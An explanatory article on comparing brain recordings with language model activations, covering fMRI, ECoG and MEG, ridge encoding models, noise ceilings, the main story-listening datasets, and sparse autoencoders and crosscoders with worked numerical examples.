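# Comparing brain recordings and language model activations through shared sparse features

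## Brain recordings, model activations and what it means to compare them

A scanner can record a person's brain activity over time as they listen to a story. A language model (LM), a neural network trained to predict text, can process the transcript of the same story, and researchers can record every value it computes. Because both records come from the same text, researchers have compared them since about 2018 to study how similarly brains and language models handle language. Most of these studies measure how well one record predicts the other. A newer approach, mainly represented by the Brain-LM crosscoder of 2026, describes both records with one shared set of features. A feature here is a learned pattern together with its strength at each moment. Researchers use this approach to find out which features belong to the brain, which to the model and which to both.

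### What fMRI, ECoG and MEG record

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent comparisons of brains and models, all based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which they call the most widely used method in the field. fMRI detects changes in the blood rather than neurons firing. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, explain that active tissue uses 10–15% more oxygen, but the blood flow to it rises by 30–50%, so the tissue ends up with more oxygen-rich blood than before. Blood that has lost its oxygen weakens the magnetic signal, so the signal rises as fresh blood replaces it. This is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The rise is typically only 0.6–0.8% of the baseline, and changes caused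 by breathing, heartbeat and head movement can easily mask it. The BOLD signal also follows the electrical activity of incoming and local processing more closely than it follows the spikes that neurons send to distant regions.

The BOLD signal lags behind neural activity. Koc and colleagues put its peak at 4–6 seconds after the activity and its return to baseline at about 12–20 seconds. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, put the peak at 6–8 seconds. The timing varies between people and between brain regions, which may explain some of the difference between these estimates.

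The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue that each yield one number per scan. *fMRI Encoding and Decoding with LLMs* (Liu and Kobayashi, 2026) analyses recordings from three listeners, each with between 81,000 and 95,000 voxels in the cortex. Each voxel is a cube with sides of 2.6 mm. The interval between two scans, called the repetition time (TR), is 2 seconds in these recordings. The 30-minute podcast played to participants in *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) has over 5,000 words, or nearly three a second. At that rate, one scan spans five or six words. Since the response to each word lasts more than ten seconds, the number in a voxel combines responses to thirty words or more.

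fMRI may blur timing less than researchers once thought. Early models of the blood response led them to expect no useful signal above about 0.15 cycles per second, but *The temporal specificity of BOLD fMRI* cites experiments in which the BOLD signal followed stimuli at up to 0.75 cycles per second. Even at that rate, one cycle spans three or four words, so a pattern found in fMRI data is unlikely to track single words.

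Two other methods don't rely on blood flow, which changes slowly. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of the brain, usually in patients with epilepsy. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of neural currents from outside the head. Both track brain activity at the scale of milliseconds but cover less of the brain. The resolutions below come from Zhang and colleagues.

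| Method | Resolution in space | Resolution in time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | millimetres | seconds | whole brain, with signal loss near the sinuses and ear canals |
| ECoG | millimetres | under a millisecond | only where electrodes lie |
| MEG | under a centimetre | milliseconds | mainly the folds of the cortex; poor for deep structures |

The nine patients studied by Zada and colleagues had 1,330 electrodes in total. Grid contacts were 5 or 10 mm apart, and signals were sampled 512 or 2,048 times a second. Clinicians chose the positions for medical reasons alone, so every patient's coverage is different. Among eight people who heard the same podcast in another study, the number of language-sensitive electrodes ranged from 8 to 43 per patient (Bhattacharjee, Zada and colleagues, *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment with large language models*).

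A recording with finer timing is not necessarily more informative about what the person perceived. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) compared recording methods using pictures. With MEG, image content was easiest to recover 380 milliseconds after the picture appeared; with fMRI, it was easiest after 4.5–5.2 seconds. But with a similar number of pictures for each method, the best linear decoding came from a high-field (7 tesla) fMRI scanner, with a correlation of 0.238, compared with 0.057 for MEG. The ranking might differ for text, where the order and timing of words matter more.

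### What a language model contributes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. This vector is static, so the token "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this token and the others it has access to (in most models, only the earlier ones) and adds it to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" reflects its context and differs between the two sentences.

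The values inside the network are called its activations, and researchers usually compare those of the residual stream with brain recordings. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) mainly uses activations from layer 12 of gemma-2-2b, a small open model with a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token. Since a scan covers several tokens, researchers commonly average the token vectors over the scan or over a whole sentence.

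A language model produces the same activations each time it processes the same text, but brain recordings from a person who hears the same story twice differ, often by a lot. Any measure of agreement between the activations and the recordings therefore has to allow for noise in the recordings.

### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

The standard tool is the encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from features of the stimulus. For a single voxel, let *y* be the list of its responses, one per scan, and let *X* be a table with one row of LM activations per scan. Ridge regression finds the weights *w* that minimise

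‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + α‖*w*‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and researchers choose its strength, α, by trying several values on parts of the training data. The penalty is needed because the table usually has many columns and few rows. Liu and Kobayashi, for example, had 291 usable scans of one story and activation vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries. With so many weights, a regression without the penalty could fit the training scans perfectly, including their noise. Researchers fit a separate regression for each voxel.

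Encoding models usually account for the delay of the blood response by including time-shifted copies of each feature, as *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes. With a TR of 2 seconds, the model includes each feature five times, shifted by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, so its prediction for second 30 uses the stimulus at seconds 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30. This lets the model fit a separate response curve for each voxel instead of assuming a single delay for the whole brain.

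To score the model, researchers use it to predict brain responses to text not used in fitting, then correlate the predictions with the recordings. López-Cardona and colleagues found this procedure in 22 of the 25 studies they reviewed, and the resulting correlation is often called a brain score. Raw scores tend to be low. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted ECoG signals from the activations of GPT-2 XL, an older LM, and reached an average peak correlation of 0.188. When they kept only the part of each patient's signal that was shared across patients, the score rose to 0.257 with the same LM, so a good part of the shortfall came from the recordings. In a control on the shared signal, accuracy fell to about zero when they shuffled which activations went with which word, which indicates that the scores were not due to chance.

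Raw correlations are easier to interpret relative to the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect model could reach. An encoding model makes the same prediction every time a stimulus is repeated, so it can explain only the part of the response that also repeats. Researchers estimate that part by presenting a stimulus several times. Liu and Kobayashi used a story that each person heard ten times, averaged the responses to the odd and even repetitions separately, and correlated the two averages. If this correlation, *r*, is 0.3 for a voxel, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), gives 0.46 after correcting for the fact that each average uses only half the data. That is the share of variance in the full average that the stimulus could account for. Its square root, 0.68, is the noise ceiling for a model's correlation with the full average. An encoding model with a raw correlation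 of 0.34 on this voxel therefore reaches half the ceiling.

Dividing by the ceiling magnifies errors where the ceiling is low, so researchers tend to leave out unreliable voxels. Lepori and colleagues kept only those above a set signal-to-noise ratio. The normalised score then describes only the voxels that were kept, so it can be high even if large parts of the brain were left out.

Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, trace the move from static word vectors to contextual activations to work that began with Jain and Huth in 2018. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)*, fitted ridge regressions to the activations of individual layers. The method's two best-known results date from this period. Contextual activations predict brain activity better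 than static word vectors do, and a model's middle layers predict it better than its last ones. López-Cardona and colleagues find that studies from 2023 to 2025 still support the middle-layer advantage. Zada and colleagues reproduced the advantage of context on their ECoG data, where activations from the middle layer of GPT-2 XL gave the highest scores at the most electrodes. Simple acoustic features did better in the early auditory cortex, as expected of a region that processes sound.

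Liu and Kobayashi report a partial exception. In their fMRI data, static vectors remained competitive with contextual activations and sometimes beat them. But context had little chance to help in their set-up, because they used only the last layer and fed the model two seconds of speech at a time. They also trained and tested the regression on repetitions of the same story, so the test text was not new to it. The result is therefore weak evidence about context in general.

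### Prediction, geometry and features

According to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, a good brain score shows only that some of the information in the features is also present in the brain activity. It doesn't show whether the two systems organise that information in the same way. Someone comparing the two might be asking any of three questions.

Researchers can compare brain recordings and model activations in three ways. Encoding models test whether one system's activity can predict the other's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether the two systems have the same geometry, meaning that stimuli that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. It computes the distances between all pairs of stimuli within each system, then compares the two sets of distances. The third way is to test whether the two systems use the same features, meaning that they break the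 stimulus down into the same parts.

An invented example shows how these can differ. It has four sentences and a voxel that responds with strength 3 to a person, 1 to a place and 4 to both. Set A describes each sentence by two features, "person" and "place". Set B uses the sum and difference of those two features.

| Sentence | A: person | A: place | B: sum | B: difference | Voxel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
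| The nurse smiled. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The valley was dark. | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The nurse crossed the valley. | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| It depends. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From set A, the regression predicts the voxel as 3 × person + 1 × place. From set B, it predicts the voxel as 2 × sum + 1 × difference. These predictions are identical for every sentence, so the two sets get the same correlation score, even though only set A has a feature for people. The ridge penalty does not distinguish the sets either, because a penalty of α on set A has the same effect as a penalty of 2α on set B, and the researchers tune α.

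RSA cannot distinguish these two sets either. Every distance in set B is √2 times the corresponding distance in set A, so the geometry is the same up to scale even though the features differ. Two sets can also give equal predictions but have different geometry. Multiplying the "person" column of set A by ten does not change the predictions of a regression without a penalty, which uses a weight of 0.3 instead of 3, but it does change the distances. The sentence about the nurse crossing the valley was equally far from the first and second sentences, and is now ten times farther from the second than from the first.

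Something similar happens with real data. Lepori and colleagues predicted the voxel responses of eight people to 200 sentences, once from the dense residual stream and once from a small selection of sparse features, on average 18 per voxel. The scores were nearly the same. This case is milder than the invented one because the sparse features were themselves computed from the residual stream, but it shows that a score doesn't determine which description to choose.

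### The sparse autoencoder

If scores cannot distinguish set A from set B, choosing between them requires another criterion. The usual one is sparsity, the preference for descriptions in which few features are active at once. Describing the four sentences takes four non-zero entries with set A and five with set B. The gap can become very large on longer lists, where most sentences don't mention a nurse, a valley or most other things.

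A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such a description. It takes an activation vector *x* and passes it through two steps. The encoder computes a strength for each feature in a long list, and sets negative values to zero:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, in which each feature *i* contributes its own fixed pattern *d*ᵢ, the decoder vector:

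*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *W*, *b*, *c* and the decoder vectors are learned. In its common form, training minimises the loss

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

where the first term rewards a faithful reconstruction and the second charges for every unit of feature strength. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The decoder vectors usually have to keep a length of one, since otherwise the network could dodge the charge by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

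Suppose an SAE is trained on only the two columns of set B in the example. With *c* at zero and room for two features, the sparsest exact reconstruction has one feature for people, with a decoder vector along (1, 1), and one for places, along (1, −1). These two features recover set A. If the SAE can use a third feature, the sparsest reconstruction adds a separate one for sentences that contain both, so what an SAE finds depends partly on how many features it can use.

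In practice, the list of features is much longer than the vector. The SAEs that Lepori and colleagues used turn the 2,304 numbers in a gemma-2-2b activation vector into about 16,000 or 32,000 features. The list is longer because networks are thought to store more features than they have dimensions, so that each number mixes several features. This hypothesis is called superposition. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. In Lepori and colleagues' study, for example, one feature responds to descriptions of public figures and another to questions. These labels are interpretations, and a feature is best thought of as a candidate unit of meaning.

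An SAE trained on LM activations describes only the LM. A crosscoder uses one list of feature strengths *f* but a separate decoder for each system, so the same features must reconstruct both the brain recording and the LM's activations.

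## The brain datasets and how text is matched to scans

A crosscoder learns from pairs, each made up of a brain recording and the LM activations for the words the person was hearing around that time. Longer listening gives more pairs, and their quality depends on the scanner, the person and how researchers line up words with scans. Four datasets matter most for work on sparse features.

| Dataset | People | What each person heard | Recording | Repeats |
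|---|---|---|---|---|
| English podcast stories | 8 | 27 stories, about 6 hours; three people heard about 16 hours | 3-tesla fMRI, one scan every 2 s | one story, five times or more |
| 7-tesla sentences | 8 | 200 separate sentences | 7-tesla fMRI | every sentence, three times |
| *Le Petit Prince* | 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers | one audiobook, 94–99 minutes | 3-tesla fMRI, one scan every 2 s | none |
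| Podcast ECoG | 9 | one podcast segment, 30 minutes | 1,330 electrodes | none |

### English podcast stories

*A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes scans of eight people in Austin, Texas, listening to stories from *The Moth*, a storytelling podcast. Each person heard 26 stories once, for 320 minutes in total, and a 27th, "Where There's Smoke", once in each of five sessions, for another 50 minutes in total. The scans cover the whole cortex in 2.6 mm voxels. A listener transcribed every story by hand, software aligned the transcript with the audio, and the researchers checked the timing of each word.

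Studies of this dataset report different numbers of stories. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, count 27 stories and about six hours per person. The Brain-LM crosscoder comes from a Japanese conference paper by 青木, 濵田 and colleagues (2026), *クロスコーダーを用いた脳と言語モデルにおける内部表現の特徴量比較*, which uses 83 stories from one participant, UTS03. Both counts fit the data because three of the eight people (UTS01, UTS02 and UTS03) came back for ten more sessions. Only these three have data for more than 27 stories, so a study of all eight is limited to 27.

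The exact size of the extended set is less clear. LeBel and colleagues give 57 extra stories in one passage and 55 in another, for a total of 84 or 82. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) reports 83 for the same three people, while *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) lists 98. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) reports only 26 stories for the basic set. Readers therefore can't tell how much data a study used from the dataset's name alone.

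青木 and colleagues chose UTS03 because this person's data are the best in the set on three measures that LeBel and colleagues report: little head movement, similar responses each time the test story played, and high encoding scores. The choice is sensible for a first attempt, but it means the crosscoder results come from a favourable case. Participants UTS06 to UTS08 moved the most, and a crosscoder trained on them might find fewer shared features only because their recordings are noisier.

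The stories are also a narrow sample of language. In each, one speaker talks about personal experience, with no dialogue. Only one story in the basic set, "Where There's Smoke", is repeated, so a voxel that responds to something absent from it can look unpredictable when it isn't. The extended set has less of this problem because the three returning participants heard three stories between four and ten times each, according to *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*.

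### Sentences, an audiobook and a podcast

In the 7-tesla dataset, which Tuckute and colleagues published in 2025, eight proficient English speakers heard 200 varied sentences in a shuffled order, three times each, according to Lepori and colleagues. A regression estimated how strongly each voxel responded to each sentence, and Lepori and colleagues averaged the three estimates to get one number per voxel per sentence instead of a time series. This removes most of the timing problems described in the next part, because the regression already accounts for the slow blood response. But it leaves only 200 data points per voxel, and the sentences aren't part of a story, so features that depend on earlier paragraphs, such as who a pronoun refers to, are unlikely to appear.

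*Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus* (Li, Bhattasali and colleagues, 2022) describes fMRI scans of 112 people, who each listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The English version has 15,376 words, the Chinese 16,009 and the French 15,391, and each was split into nine runs of about ten minutes. After every run, participants answered four questions about the plot. The French speakers' answers are missing, but English speakers got 89.5% right and Chinese speakers 86.4%, so they were following the story.

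Each language was recorded at a different site, which is the main limitation. The English speakers were scanned at Cornell University, the Chinese speakers at Jiangsu Normal University, and the French speakers at NeuroSpin near Paris, which used a different make of scanner from the other two. Differences between sites could therefore explain apparent differences between languages. Li and colleagues also advise against pooling the three groups, because corresponding words occur at different times in each version.

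Nobody heard the book twice, so researchers cannot estimate a noise ceiling from repeats. In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) estimated it from agreement between listeners and got correlations of 0.23 to 0.25 for the three languages. This ceiling leaves out responses that are reliable in one person but absent in others, so it may be too low for an individual brain. Some studies use much less than the full corpus. For their work on sparse autoencoders, Guo and colleagues used scans of 15 Chinese speakers listening to two chapters and 12 French speakers listening to one.

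The ECoG podcast dataset uses a segment of the radio programme *This American Life* and recordings from the nine patients described in the previous section. Zada and colleagues provide both the cleaned recordings and their high-gamma power, the strength of the signal between 70 and 200 cycles per second, which researchers use as an index of local neural activity. They note that high-gamma power may miss linguistic information in slower rhythms. Not every electrode is usable, and *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* keeps 1,268 of the 1,330.

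### From tokens to scans

Since about six words fall between two scans, researchers have to turn several activation vectors into one LM vector per scan.

The first step is to give every vector a time. LeBel and colleagues place each word at its midpoint in the audio. When an LM splits a word into several tokens, researchers often average the token vectors first, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues do.

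The second step is to resample. The simplest method averages all the words that fall within one two-second window, but then a word just before the boundary counts entirely towards one scan and a word just after it entirely towards the next. LeBel and colleagues use a Lanczos filter, which changes smoothly with time. If word *j* has activation vector *x*ⱼ and occurs at time *t*ⱼ, the LM vector for a scan at time *t* is

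*x*(*t*) = Σⱼ *L*(*t* − *t*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ

where *L* is the weight of a word at that distance from the scan. With *u* as the distance divided by the TR, the standard formula is

*L* = sinc(*u*) · sinc(*u*/*a*) for |*u*| < *a*, and 0 beyond that

where sinc(*u*) = sin(π*u*)/(π*u*) and *a* sets the width of the filter. Taking *a* = 3 and a TR of 2 seconds, a word at the moment of the scan has a weight of 1, a word one second away 0.61, a word two seconds away 0 and a word three seconds away −0.14. The small negative weights help the filter remove changes faster than 0.25 cycles per second, the fastest that one scan every two seconds can capture.

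The filter sums the words' vectors rather than averaging them. LeBel and colleagues point out that this assumes the brain's total response is the sum of its responses to individual words. Summing also tends to produce larger LM vectors for fast speech than for slow speech. The brain responds to speech rate too, so part of any match between the two records could come from the number of words rather than their meaning. LeBel and colleagues supply word rate as a separate feature so that researchers can control for this.

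The third step allows for the delay of the blood response. There are three common ways to do it:

- **Stacking.** LeBel and colleagues use the time-shifted copies that are usual in encoding models, with delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The table becomes four times as wide. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, each scan gets 16,384 columns.
- **Averaging.** 青木 and colleagues take the mean of the vectors from the same four time points, which keeps the width at 4,096. This gives the four delays equal weight in every voxel.
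- **Convolution.** In both of their studies, Guo and colleagues apply a standard curve for the blood response, which rises and falls in a fixed way, before reducing the result to one value per scan.

Stacking suits an encoding model, which only has to predict brain recordings. A crosscoder also has to reconstruct its LM input, and with stacking, much of its capacity would go to reconstructing four overlapping copies of the same text. Averaging avoids this, but the crosscoder then never receives the activations of a single word, because at three words a second the four time points together draw on roughly 24 words or more.

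Lepori and colleagues run every token through a sparse autoencoder and then average the feature strengths over the sentence, so a feature active on one token out of 24 remains at a 24th of its strength. The Brain-LM crosscoder averages the activations first and then extracts features. Its encoder sets weak features to zero, so a feature active on only a few tokens may be lost. The crosscoder is therefore better suited to finding what a passage is about than what a particular word does.

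ECoG needs no correction for blood flow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues average the signal over a 200-millisecond window, which they slide in 25-millisecond steps from two seconds before each word to two seconds after it. They fit a separate model at each of the 161 positions, which shows when the LM activations best predict the brain signal.

The beginning and end of each recording tend to be unreliable, so LeBel and colleagues cut 20 seconds from each end of every scan, 10 of silence and 10 of story. The same moments must also be removed from the LM table.

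### Splitting by whole stories

To test a model fairly, researchers need test scans that don't too closely resemble any in the training data. Randomly selected scans would not meet this requirement, because the blood response to one word lasts for several scans, making neighbouring scans partly copies of each other. The LM vectors also overlap. With delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, two consecutive scans share three of their four time points. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, a model could score well by memorising.

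青木 and colleagues therefore split the data by whole stories, with 58 for training, 8 for validation (checking progress and choosing settings) and 17 for testing. Guo and colleagues also keep stories whole in their study of sparse autoencoders, leaving out six or seven at a time. The same concern applies within the training set, so LeBel and colleagues set aside continuous blocks of 40 scans, or 80 seconds, when they tune the ridge penalty, because these are several times longer than the blood response.

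This is harder with a single long text. For *Le Petit Prince*, Guo and colleagues leave out one of the nine runs at a time, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues divide the podcast into ten continuous segments. Both methods keep nearly all neighbouring time points together. But the training and test parts still share a narrator, characters and subject, so a good score is weaker evidence of performance on new text than a good score on an unfamiliar story would be.

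### Scans, voxels and dictionary size

fMRI data usually has many voxels and few scans. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* reports 9,189 training scans per person, from about five hours of stories, and roughly 90,000 voxels. The extended set is about three times as long. LeBel and colleagues report 949 minutes without repeats, which leaves about 27,700 scans after trimming. If the 58 training stories are of average length, the Brain-LM crosscoder trains on about 19,000 of these scans.

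The crosscoder has 1,024 features, far fewer than most dictionaries trained on a language model alone. For example, Guo and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 features for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 15,000 tokens per feature. The crosscoder also uses a version of Llama-3.1-8B, which makes the two easy to compare.

| | Brain-LM crosscoder | LM-only sparse autoencoder |
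|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 19,000 scans | 500 million tokens |
| Features | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Examples per feature | about 19 | about 15,000 |
| Features active at once | 64 | about 50 |
| Examples in which an average feature is active | about 1,200 | about 760,000 |

The last row is the most useful because the crosscoder can only learn a feature from examples in which that feature is active. The 1,200 scans probably represent only a few hundred separate occasions, since consecutive scans overlap so much, and they come from only 58 stories. If a topic, such as a particular illness, appears in two of those stories, the crosscoder has very little to learn from and might confuse the topic with the storyteller's voice.

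The crosscoder also has many weights relative to its training data. Each feature needs one decoder weight for every voxel and one for every number in the residual stream, or about 94,000 in total. With 1,024 features, this comes to 96 million weights, around 5,000 for each training scan. The sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has about 270 million weights, but that is roughly one for every two training tokens. Each scan does provide a value for every voxel, but nearby voxels tend to have similar values, so a scan contains far fewer than 90,000 independent measurements.

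More scanning can't close this gap, because at three words a second, a person would have to listen for four or five years without a break to hear 500 million tokens. More data from one person still helps. LeBel and colleagues trained encoding models on separate sets of stories and compared the weights, which became more alike as the sets grew. The average prediction score levelled off, but it includes many voxels that have little to do with meaning. For a crosscoder, stable weights matter more than the score, because researchers use the weights to decide what a feature represents and which system it belongs to.

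Another way to handle the shortage of brain data is to learn the features from text alone and use that data only to select among them. Lepori and colleagues did this with the 7-tesla dataset, whose 200 sentences are too few to train a dictionary of 32,000 features. A dictionary learned from text alone can't contain features that exist only in the brain, so 青木 and colleagues train theirs on both brain recordings and model activations, despite the small sample.

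### One person at a time, or several together

Combining recordings from several people would provide more data, but a voxel in one brain has no exact counterpart in another. The broad layout of language areas is similar across people, but the fine layout differs. The problem is worse with ECoG, because no two patients have electrodes in the same places. Most researchers therefore fit a separate model for each person and average only the scores across people.

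The simplest form of pooling is to stretch every brain to a standard shape and average the signals at each location. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* does this for the *Le Petit Prince* dataset, creating one "average subject" per language with 4 mm voxels. Averaging over 49 people removes a lot of noise, but also any detail whose position varies from person to person.

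A shared response model aligns people by what their brains do instead of where they do it. Let *X*ᵢ be the recordings of person *i*, with one row per electrode and one column per word. The method looks for a small set of time courses *S*, common to everyone, and a matrix *W*ᵢ for each person that translates *S* into that person's electrodes. It minimises

Σᵢ ‖*X*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ*S*‖², with *W*ᵢᵀ*W*ᵢ = *I*

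The condition on *W*ᵢ makes its columns perpendicular and of length one. People can have different numbers of electrodes, but they must all hear the same thing at the same point in their recordings.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this to eight patients from the podcast study, who had 184 language-sensitive electrodes in total. They used five common time courses because one patient had only eight such electrodes. GPT-2 XL activations predicted these time courses with a peak correlation of 0.405, about 200 milliseconds after the word. Translating the common time courses back into each patient's electrodes produced the rise from 0.188 to 0.257 already mentioned.

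Reducing many electrodes to five signals could raise the score by itself, so the researchers also compressed all the electrodes to five components with principal component analysis, which does not align people. The score was significantly lower. They also tested whether the common time courses carry over to someone new. They learned *S* from seven patients, used part of the podcast to fit *W* for the eighth, and then predicted the activity at that patient's electrodes during a held-out segment from the other seven patients' recordings alone. The correlation averaged 0.284 and ranged from 0.216 to 0.368. For one patient with electrodes only in the right hemisphere, the correlation was 0.305 even when the other patients contributed only left-hemisphere electrodes.

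The researchers cleaned the test recordings in the same way as the training recordings. The rise in the electrode scores therefore means that the LM activations got better at predicting the part of the signal that people share, but not necessarily the raw signal.

This would also affect a crosscoder trained on pooled data. The eight listeners in LeBel and colleagues' dataset heard the same 27 stories, so a shared response model could be fitted to their scans. It would suppress noise that occurs in only one person's scans, including some of the scanner artefacts that can be mistaken for brain-specific features, but also real responses that only one person has. A brain-specific feature would then be one that several people have and the LM lacks, which is closer to how most readers would understand the term. 青木 and colleagues name tests on several people as a next step.

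## Crosscoders: one sparse dictionary for two systems

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024) to study artificial networks. In a language model, a feature that one layer computes often stays in the residual stream for many layers. If researchers train a separate SAE on each layer, each SAE learns the feature again, and nothing links the copies. Lindsey and colleagues instead trained a single dictionary on all the layers at once. On an 18-layer model, it reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, although it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss.

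The same equations work if the activations come from two models instead of two layers. Lindsey and colleagues also tried this, and described their results as preliminary, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting. Researchers later adapted the two-model version to brain recordings.

### The code, the decoders and the loss

Call the two systems A and B, and let *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ be their activations for the same piece of text. The two vectors can have different lengths. Each system has its own encoder, and the crosscoder adds the outputs of both before setting negative values to zero. The result is one list of feature strengths, the code:

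*f* = ReLU(*W*ᴬ*x*ᴬ + *W*ᴮ*x*ᴮ + *b*)

Each system also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that system's activations from the common code:

*x̂*ᴬ = *c*ᴬ + *f*₁*d*₁ᴬ + *f*₂*d*₂ᴬ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙᴬ

*x̂*ᴮ = *c*ᴮ + *f*₁*d*₁ᴮ + *f*₂*d*₂ᴮ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙᴮ

Feature *i* therefore has one strength, *f*ᵢ, but two decoder vectors, *d*ᵢᴬ and *d*ᵢᴮ. Training minimises the loss

‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖)

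The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the summed lengths (norms) of its decoder vectors. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the decoder vectors don't need to have length one, because halving a feature's strength and doubling its decoder vectors leaves the penalty unchanged. The lengths can therefore differ between the two systems, and researchers treat them as a sign of how much each system uses the feature.

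Under this definition, two systems share a feature if it is active on the same inputs in both. Its two decoder vectors don't have to point in the same direction, which matters for brains and language models because a direction in voxel space has no counterpart in a residual stream.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B are tiny networks with two activations each, and a trained crosscoder has three features. The labels are invented.

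| Feature | Decoder in A | Decoder in B | Sum of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: question | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| 2: recipe | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 3: refusal | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Feature 1 ("question") is shared, feature 2 ("recipe") is specific to A, and feature 3 ("refusal") is specific to B. The encoder computes the strength of "question" as half of A's first activation plus half of B's second. The strength of "recipe" is A's second activation, and the strength of "refusal" is B's first. All the constants *b* and *c* are zero, and λ is 0.4.

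Both networks now process a question that B is going to refuse. Their activations are *x*ᴬ = (2.1, −0.1) and *x*ᴮ = (1.0, 1.9).

In the code *f*, the "question" feature gets ½ × 2.1 + ½ × 1.9 = 2. The "recipe" feature would get −0.1, which becomes 0, and the "refusal" feature gets 1. So *f* = (2, 0, 1).

The reconstruction of A is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0) = (2, 0), and the reconstruction of B is 2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 2).

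A's reconstruction is off by 0.1 in both entries, so its squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. B's is off by 0.1 in one entry, so its squared error is 0.01. The penalty is 0.4 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 2. The total loss is 2.03.

Both systems also need a similar scale. If B's activations and decoder vectors in the example were ten times larger, its reconstruction error would be a hundred times larger, and training would mostly reduce B's error. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately.

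### How a decoder shrinks to zero

The reconstruction of A still misses −0.1 in the second entry. A short decoder vector in A for "refusal", say (0, −*s*), could reduce this error. The squared error in that entry would fall from 0.01 to (0.1 − *s*)², a drop of 0.2*s* − *s*². But the penalty would rise by 0.4*s*, which is more than the drop for any positive *s*. The best length is therefore exactly zero, and the feature stays specific to B. In real training, the crosscoder weighs error against penalty over all inputs together, so a decoder vector stays nonzero only if it reduces the error enough on average.

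This depends on how the penalty combines the two lengths. If it instead treated both decoder vectors as one long vector and used its length, √(‖*d*ᴬ‖² + ‖*d*ᴮ‖²), the penalty for "refusal" would be √(*s*² + 1), which barely grows while *s* is small. The best *s* would then be about 0.08 instead of zero, so "refusal" would have a small decoder vector in A. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirm that summing the two lengths encourages exclusive features, while the joint length does not produce them. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, so it may be preferable when researchers don't need to find exclusive features.

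The same mechanism can also remove a decoder vector that makes a small but real contribution, which is one source of falsely "specific" features.

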